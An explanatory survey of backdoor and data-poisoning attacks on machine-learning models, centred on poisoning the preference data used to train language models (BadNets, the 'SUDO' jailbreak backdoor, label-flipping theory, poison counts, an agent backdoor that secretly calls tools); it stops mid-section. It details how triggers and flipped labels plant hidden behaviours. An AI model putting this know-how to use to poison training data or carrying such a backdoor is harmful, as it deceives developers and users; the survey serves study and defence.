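# Backdoor attacks on large language models and the poisoning of human feedback data

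## Backdoors, preference data and how language models are trained

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Without the signal, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing gives them no reason to suspect a backdoor. An attacker can plant one through data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants.

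Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from several kinds of data, including judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A person or another model makes each judgement, and developers use thousands of them to make a model helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with harm. Anyone who supplies judgements has some influence over the finished model, and an attacker can try to use that influence to plant a backdoor.

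### From stamped images to poisoned text

The classic demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), concerns image classifiers. It considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and checks only its accuracy on images held back for testing. A dishonest firm can pass that check and still deliver a compromised network. In the first experiment, the researchers copied some training images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label to a digit of their choosing, and added the copies to the training set. That corner is dark in every original image, so the bright pixel predicted the false label perfectly, and training strengthens whatever predicts the label. The resulting network misread unmarked digits at most 0.17 percentage points more often than an honestly trained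 one, but gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of marked digits.

Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on photographs of American traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

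The dishonest firm in *BadNets* controls the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only slip in a few examples, as one dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The target was a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images. Around 50 poisoned images were enough to make the system identify faces carrying a chosen pattern as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, with a success rate above 90%.

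Text classifiers have the same weakness. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, took negative film reviews, inserted an innocuous sentence about having seen a film the previous weekend, and relabelled the reviews as positive. When these poisoned reviews made up 1% of a 10,000-review training set, the classifier labelled as positive about 95% of negative reviews that contained the sentence. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

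An attacker can also poison a model before the victim trains it. Many developers download a general-purpose language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tampered with the weights (the learned numbers) of such a model so that rare letter strings such as "cf" would act as triggers after fine-tuning. The victim's data rarely contains these strings, so fine-tuning barely changes the model's internal representation of them. After fine-tuning on clean sentiment data, the triggers made the model classify every negative test sentence as positive in most of the conditions the researchers tried.

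All of these models choose from a short list of labels. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) also attacked a model that generates text. They fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, poisoned so that the model would write negatively about the iPhone whenever the phrase "Apple iPhone" came up. This was harder than fooling a classifier. In their sentiment experiments, the attack succeeded completely with 50 poisoned examples that openly contained the trigger phrase, whereas the language model only began to produce negative text at about that number. They also found poisoned examples that shared no words with the trigger, so a victim who searched the training data for "iPhone" would not find them. With 150 of these disguised examples, nearly 20% of the model's continuations were negative.

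Wallace and colleagues also changed the kind of trigger. Instead of a string like "cf", which nobody types into a film review by accident, they used a mention of the iPhone, which many people write about. Innocent users can then set off the backdoor themselves, without the attacker being present.

### Triggers, payloads and rates

The *trigger* is the signal that switches a backdoor on, such as a pixel, word, phrase, topic or date. The *payload* is the behaviour that the trigger switches on, such as a wrong label, a hostile tone or compliance with a request the model would otherwise refuse.

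The *poison rate* is the share of a training set that the attacker controls, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which set is meant. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. They found that poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts. Those 90 examples made up less than 0.4% of the whole training set.

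The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour once the trigger is there. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{eval}}}\left[\pi(T(x)) \in B\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from the test set $D_{\text{eval}}$, $T(x)$ is the same prompt with the trigger added, $\pi$ is the finished model, and $B$ is the set of outputs that count as the payload. For a classifier, checking membership of $B$ is trivial. For a model that writes, somebody has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful or negative, and the success rate depends on that decision. It also needs a baseline. In the sentiment experiments of Kurita and colleagues, an unpoisoned model already misread 4.2% of the triggered negative sentences as positive.

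*Stealth* means that the poisoned model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one on inputs without the trigger. If an attack has a high success rate but poor stealth, the model's owner would probably notice that the model is broken and discard it.

Data poisoning does not need a trigger. Chen and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research aimed to make a model worse overall, which a routine accuracy test exposes. Other poisoning without a trigger is subtler, such as slightly shifting a chatbot's opinions in every conversation. The distinction from backdoors is not always clear, since a trigger as common as the name of a popular product will appear in much ordinary use.

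### How a language model is trained

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at conversation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) gives an example. A large pretrained model, given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, supplied the right name and then continued with unrelated web text. A model that had been through the later stages of training answered in two sentences.

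The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example answers written by people or other models, then trains the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those answers.

Next the developer collects preference pairs. Each is a prompt with two answers, one labelled as better (*chosen*) and one as worse (*rejected*). Typically the model generates both answers and an annotator picks one. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, and Lambert notes that both can be wrong. Swapping the two labels is called *label flipping*. *Preference poisoning* is data poisoning carried out through preference pairs or user ratings, with or without a trigger.

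In a widely used public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the annotator who chose each prompt also ranked the answers to it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, exploited this arrangement to plant a backdoor with the trigger word "SUDO". They observe that giving the two jobs to different people could make the process more robust.

The pairs then serve to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A good answer should get a higher number than a bad one. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s:

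$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $x$ is a prompt, $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The reward model $r_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer $y^+$. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is about 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

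With the reward model in hand, the developer can improve the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure of collecting judgements, fitting a reward model and optimising against it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The algorithm in most of the RLHF studies on poisoning is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the quantity it tries to maximise is

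$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The language model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the probabilities it gives to all possible answers to the prompt $x$. $X$ is the collection of training prompts, and $y$ is an answer written by the model. The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second term penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that scores well, because the reward model only approximates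 human judgement.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no reinforcement learning and doesn't change the model's weights. In a related method, rejection sampling, the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The PPO objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is its probability under $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ (with $r$ the answer's score) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving that for the score gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the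 Bradley–Terry loss and the extra term cancels, since both answers share the prompt. What remains contains no reward model at all:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y^+) - s_\pi(x,y^-)\big)\right], \qquad s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbol $s_\pi(x,y)$ replaces the reward model's score. It is positive when training has made the answer $y$ more probable than it was under $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, and negative when less probable. The other symbols are the same as before. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from the SFT model. Each preference pair now trains the language model directly.

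### Who supplies the judgements

According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives labels in weekly batches. The developer may never meet the labellers. Each human judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and a contract of around $500,000 counts as small.

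Teams without that kind of budget use public datasets. One is Anthropic's, and Rando and Tramèr ran their poisoning experiments on its harmlessness portion, as did Sanderson and colleagues. NVIDIA has released several sets of human preferences under the name HelpSteer. UltraFeedback, which helped to make DPO popular, contains a language model's judgements rather than people's. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it, so outsiders can rarely trace where the labels came from.

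Users of a deployed chatbot also supply judgements when they press thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two answers. Some companies train on these ratings, while others use them only for evaluation. If a company trains on them, anyone with an account could submit poisoned ratings.

Finally, a language model can do the judging. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early large-scale case, in which a model compared two answers using a written principle. Such a label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's labels are consistent but can all be biased in the same direction. Model labels therefore offer some protection against a lone dishonest annotator, but much less if someone has compromised the judging model, because its errors would then affect the whole dataset.

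It is hard to tell how much current training still depends on human preferences, because the leading companies do not publish their training mixtures, but the direction of change is clearer. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace it from the standard sequence of 2022 and 2023, which was SFT, a reward model and then reinforcement learning. In 2024, open projects settled on SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs code the model has written. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek put large-scale training with verifiable rewards at the centre of its R1 model. By 2026, several leading developers were training a set of specialist models and then merging their skills into one.

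In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation between the same two researchers, Timbers says that DPO has largely vanished from the leading recipes and that preferences now enter through the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert, who has built such recipes, adds that reward models are no longer the main target of that reinforcement learning, and guesses that judgements from models now play a much bigger role than human ones.

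Developers still train language models on preferences. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained on automatically checked answers still go through large amounts of RLHF, and that the leading companies regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of training signal in areas where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to score each answer. A program cannot determine, for example, whether a refusal was reasonable or whether a description of a company was fair. Preferences probably make up a smaller share of training than they did in 2023, but they still affect the behaviours that someone poisoning preference data would most want to change.

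The experiments so far have used older training recipes than these. Rando and Tramèr used SFT, a reward model and PPO on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Sanderson and colleagues used PPO and DPO on models with up to 8 billion. Their poison rates were measured on those pipelines, and nobody outside the leading companies can say how well they carry over to a 2026 model trained with a dozen specialist teacher models.

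## How a poisoned preference differs from a classic backdoor

In *BadNets* and the attacks that followed it, the attacker writes both the input that carries the trigger and the output that the model should learn. An attacker can do the same when poisoning a language model's supervised fine-tuning data. For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, paired harmful questions containing a trigger phrase with full harmful answers.

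A preference pair has more parts, and an attacker may control only some of them. Someone who can add entries to the dataset can write the prompt and both answers and decide which answer counts as better. Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) studied injected pairs of this kind in *Best-of-Venom*. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the annotator writes the prompt, but a model writes the two answers.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, argue that the most realistic attacker is even weaker, an annotator who receives finished pairs of responses and can only label them. Their tests used RLHFPoison, a method from Wang and colleagues (2024) that picks labels to flip so that the trained model writes longer answers. Finally, an ordinary chatbot user can write a prompt and rate the response.

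| Attacker's position | Prompt | Answers | Judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies fine-tuning examples | Attacker writes it | Attacker writes the one answer | None | Harmful answers after a trigger phrase (Souly and colleagues) |
| Adds whole preference pairs | Attacker can write it | Attacker can write both | Attacker chooses | *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues) |
| Annotates and writes prompts | Attacker writes it | A model writes both | Attacker chooses | The "SUDO" backdoor (Rando and Tramèr) |
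| Only labels | Fixed | Fixed | Attacker chooses | Longer answers through RLHFPoison (Kusaka and colleagues) |
| Uses a deployed chatbot | Attacker writes it | The chatbot writes them | Attacker rates them | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons |

An attacker who can only choose between the model's answers cannot reward harmful behaviour when both answers to a triggered prompt are refusals. The attacker also cannot judge the new answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr therefore assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts at that stage, so that the trigger appears there too. They expected these limits on the attacker to make RLHF harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

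Even an attacker who controls the preferred answer has less influence than one who supplies an example for the model to imitate. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. The share of poisoned pairs in which the model favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for one model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the other, yet the attack success rate on new prompts stayed limited. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO only trains the model to favour one answer relative to the other. The loss can fall because the rejected answer has become less likely, and the model may still rarely write the chosen one.

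### Why a trigger makes label flipping cheap

A small calculation with the Bradley–Terry loss, using hypothetical numbers, shows why an attacker who can flip labels would also want a trigger.

Suppose that every pair contains a harmless answer and a harmful one, and that annotators prefer the harmless answer 73% of the time. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the reward model's score for the harmless answer minus its score for the harmful one. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the harmless answer, the average loss is

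$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(m)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(m)=p$, which means $m=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p=0.73$ the fitted margin is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.99.

Now suppose an attacker flips 0.5% of the labels at random and uses no trigger. Some of the flips cancel out because 27% of the labels already favoured the harmful answer. The share $p$ drops to 0.7277 and the margin to about 0.98, changes too small for anyone to notice. The attacker would have to flip more than half of all labels at random to make the reward model favour harmful answers. An attacker who flips only labels that favour the harmless answer would need to flip just over 23% of all labels, which is still far too many for one dishonest annotator.

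Suppose instead that the flipped pairs, and no others, carry a trigger. Among prompts with the trigger, only 27% of the labels favour the harmless answer, so the best-fitting margin for those prompts is $\ln(0.27/0.73)$, or about −0.99. This holds whether the attacker controls 5% of the dataset or 0.005%, because the clean pairs contain no evidence about what the trigger means. If the attacker labelled the harmful answer as better every time, the best-fitting margin would have no lower limit.

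This assumes that the reward model can treat triggered prompts separately and that training continues until the fit is perfect. Developers deliberately prevent a perfect fit by adding a penalty for large weights (regularisation), and they often train for only one pass through the data. Both practices make the number of poisoned pairs matter again.

To see how, let $t$ be the amount by which the trigger shifts the margin, and add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}t^2$ to the total loss. With $n$ poisoned pairs and enough clean data to hold the ordinary margin $m$ at 0.99, the best $t$ solves

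$$n\,\big(\sigma(m+t)-0.27\big)+\lambda t=0$$

With $\lambda=10$, ten poisoned pairs lower the margin on triggered prompts from 0.99 to 0.62. A hundred lower it to −0.38, so the reward model favours harmful answers, and a thousand lower it to −0.90. The equation does not include the size of the clean dataset because the developer adds up the loss over all pairs. If the developer averaged the loss instead, the penalty would weigh more heavily against each pair as the dataset grew, so the share of poisoned pairs would matter.

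Short training works in a similar way. Each poisoned pair lowers $t$ slightly, and no clean pair raises it again. In a single pass, the total decrease depends on the number of poisoned pairs and on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights.

A real network has no single weight reserved for the trigger. It has to learn to respond to the trigger, which is easier when the trigger stands out more. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived this relationship exactly for a very small classifier. Their attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class of training examples and gives those examples the wrong label. If the classifier's internal features are frozen, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger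 ten times as strong. If the classifier can learn a new feature, it builds a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong.

Seddik and Seddik found the same gap in networks trained on small image collections. Strength is easy to define for a pattern on an image but much harder for a word, so the exponents may not carry over to text. The mechanism plausibly carries over, though, because language models learn their own features.

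### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Researchers usually report a poison rate, the percentage of training data that is poisoned, which makes large training sets look safe. If an attack always needs 0.1% of the data, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples when the training set is ten times larger. Souly and colleagues tested whether the required percentage stays fixed, in what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to date.

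The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model's dataset had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount this rule gives. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then a gibberish payload of random tokens.

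The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and an increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the effect was about the same.

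A second set of experiments continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and used a different payload, a switch from English to German. The poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the examples. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update). Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, which would fit the calculation above, where the trigger's effect builds up step by step.

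Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. In a formula fitted to the results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well.

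"Near-constant" describes what happens when only the amount of clean data changes. It does not mean that 250 is a universal number. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Later studies, with other models and payloads, found an even wider spread:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) concerns LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model. About 23 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the fine-tuning set, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.
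- *SilentCall* (2026) concerns a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool. Its 161 training runs varied the poisoned and clean counts separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples were nearly half of the data. From about 1,000, success was common.

*SilentCall* tests more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. A huge share was not enough when there were too few poisoned examples, which supports Souly and colleagues' earlier finding that a tiny share can be enough if the number is high enough.

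The number of poisoned examples is also an incomplete measure. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the model, the clean data, the trigger and the payload fixed. Success rates on new prompts ranged from 3% to 80%. An experimenter who picks poisoned examples at random could therefore greatly overestimate how many a careful attacker would need. Success also depends on where the attacker wants the backdoor to work. At poison rates of 10% or less, the coding agents in *Kerkoporta* (2026) sometimes showed the payload in settings like those in the training data, but never in unfamiliar ones. At 25%, the backdoor began to transfer to unfamiliar settings.

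The question is still open for preference data. Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining and supervised fine-tuning data, but not preference pairs. They point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including those on preferences, had not varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Their own payloads were simple, and their largest model was small by current standards.

The best-known result on RLHF seems to show the opposite. Rando and Tramèr found that their backdoor reached the finished language model when they poisoned 5% of the preference pairs. At 3%, it did so only if they ran PPO for two passes instead of one, and even then it was weaker than at 5%. They concluded that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees.

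The experiment is a weak test of that claim. With a dataset of about 42,500 pairs, two passes at 3% poisoning exposed the model to poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with about 2,130 times for one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But the two passes repeated the same 1,275 or so prompts, and the reward model had also learned from fewer poisoned pairs. Because the dataset size never changed, the result is equally consistent with the idea that the number of *different* poisoned pairs determines the backdoor's strength. Settling the question would require holding that number fixed while adding clean preference pairs.

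### How many labels must change

Three theoretical papers start instead from a target policy, a complete description of how the attacker wants the model to answer, and study how much preference data the attacker must change for training to produce it. To make the problem solvable, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, or that the language model is *log-linear*, meaning that the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi}$, where $\psi$ is a list of features and $\theta$ a list of adjustable weights. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

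Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, give the attacker a great deal of power. The attacker knows everything about the training set-up, adds new pairs to $\bar n$ clean ones, and can find a pair of answers whose features differ in any way desired. For RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with each answer treated as a single step, the number of added pairs that suffices is at most

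$$\hat n_{\text{RLHF}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\xi}\Big(\lambda\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2\,\bar n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\Big)$$

rounded up. Here $\omega^\dagger$ is the list of reward weights that makes the target policy optimal, $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. For DPO they prove a lower bound. Apart from rounding, the attacker needs at least

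$$\hat n_{\text{DPO}}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{sft}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2-\bar n$$

pairs, where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{sft}}$ are the weights of the target and of the starting model, and $\epsilon'$ is the error that the attacker will tolerate. Comparing the two bounds, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the starting model.

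Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, seem to overstate this work when they summarise it as showing that the attacker *needs* a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the clean dataset. The bounds that grow with $\bar n$ are upper bounds, so they give a number of pairs that is enough, and a cleverer attack might use fewer. The lower bound for DPO shrinks as $\bar n$ grows and is uninformative once the clean dataset is large, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) more carefully states that a large poisoned set "may be needed".

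Kusaka and colleagues consider the annotator who can only flip labels. Suppose that a reward model has $k$ features and the dataset has $N$ pairs. Put the differences between the two answers' features into a matrix $\Phi$, with one column for each pair, and let $\theta_O$ be the list of original labels, written as probabilities between 0 and 1. In this simplified model, the fitted reward depends on the labels only through the $k$ sums in $\Phi\theta_O$. If $N$ is much larger than $k$, many different patterns of labels give the same sums and therefore the same reward model. An attacker who already has a set of flips that works, $\theta_A$, can look for the cheapest change $\zeta$ that has the same effect:

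$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad 0\le\theta_O+\zeta\le 1$$

This is a linear program, so a standard solver can handle it. Kusaka and colleagues derive a lower bound on the cost. Let $\delta$ be the part of $\theta_A-\theta_O$ that affects the fitted reward (its projection onto the row space of $\Phi$). Any equivalent attack has a cost of at least $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$ divided by its largest absolute entry. They also show that a richer set of features never lowers the cost.

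They then tried the method on real language models, training all the weights with DPO even though the theory assumes fixed features. They started from RLHFPoison with 5% of the labels flipped. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, the method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and zero on one with 3,820 pairs, because the models had about as many features as there were pairs to exploit. On Anthropic's data, the attack with fewer flips had a weaker effect, making the smallest model's answers only 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack. It still had to flip at least about 5,500 labels to make answers longer in general, as one would expect from the toy calculation for an attack without a trigger.

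Yang and colleagues study label flips against log-linear DPO. Their main result follows from the fact that $\sigma(a)+\sigma(-a)=1$. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which training pushes the weights, with the sign reversed. Flipping the label of pair $i$ changes this gradient by

$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x_i,y_i)-\psi(x_i,y_i')\big)$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the two answers, $o_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which one the original label favoured, and $\beta$ is the strength setting from the DPO loss. The current weights $\theta$ do not appear. Each flip therefore gives the same push at every moment of training, and the attacker's problem becomes one of choosing a set of fixed arrows that add up to a particular total. That total is $-g^\dagger$, where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target. No arrow is longer than $2\beta$, so the number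 of flips must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

with $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. This one is a true lower bound, and it does grow with the dataset in ordinary cases. The clean loss is a sum over pairs, so duplicating every pair would roughly double $g^\dagger$ and the number of flips along with it. For an attack that works against the clean data everywhere, share is the right measure.

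An attack can fail even with a large enough budget, because the arrows in the dataset may not point in useful directions. Deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Yang and colleagues give conditions that rule out every attack with up to $K$ flips. One is that $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{K}$ times the spectral norm of the matrix of arrows, a measure of how strongly the arrows can reinforce one another. Their experiments on real preference data were small, with at most 401 pairs and ten flips, and they built each target from a set of flips they already knew would work. In a test with 50 pairs, their methods recovered all seven planted flips.

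None of the three papers analyses triggers as a separate case, but their equations are consistent with the toy calculation, in which only the regularisation limits the attack when no clean pair contains the trigger. An annotator who can only flip labels cannot insert a new word into the prompts, but could use a trigger already in the dataset, such as a company's name, and flip labels only on pairs that mention it. The honest labels on other pairs about the same company would counteract the flipped ones, so the attacker would need to control a large share of the pairs that mention the company, though perhaps a tiny share of the whole dataset.

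## From a poisoned reward model to a backdoored language model

The theoretical papers on label flipping assume that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, the poisoned data is used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model, and a backdoor that the reward model learns often fails to carry over to the language model. Rando and Tramèr measured both steps, and later experiments build on their set-up.

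### The "SUDO" backdoor in the reward model

Their attacker is an annotator who writes prompts for a chatbot and judges its answers. Honest annotators try to provoke harmful answers, then mark the less harmful of two answers as better. The attacker writes similar prompts, ends each with "SUDO" (a command that gives a user administrator's powers on some computers), and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to a request that the model would normally refuse and get an answer.

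Collecting new human judgements would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker. They picked pairs at random from Anthropic's harmlessness data, added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the poisoned data.

They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, once as written and once with the trigger added. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the original annotator preferred.

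| Share of preference pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

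A poison rate of 0.5%, or 212 pairs, was enough to make both reward models favour the more harmful answer in most triggered pairs. (One passage of the paper gives the rate as 0.05%, a misprint.) Accuracy without the trigger barely changed at any poison rate, so a developer who ran only the usual test would have found nothing wrong.

The 7B figures level off near 27% because the unpoisoned reward model disagrees with the annotators on about 27% of pairs. If the trigger reversed every judgement, the model would agree with the annotators on only those pairs. At a poison rate of 5%, the reversal is almost complete, which fits the earlier calculation for a trigger that appears in no clean pair.

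Choosing the poisoned pairs more carefully made no consistent difference. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the largest gap between the harmless and the harmful answer, the backdoor was weaker than with random pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and stronger at 3%. Poisoning only conversations about murder, at a rate of 3%, lowered the reward model's accuracy on the whole triggered test set to 30.2%, so the backdoor also worked on topics far beyond murder.

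### What reached the language model

Rando and Tramèr next used PPO to train language models against the poisoned 7B reward models. They gave each language model 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. They removed the trigger before scoring, so a lower score could only come from a more harmful answer.

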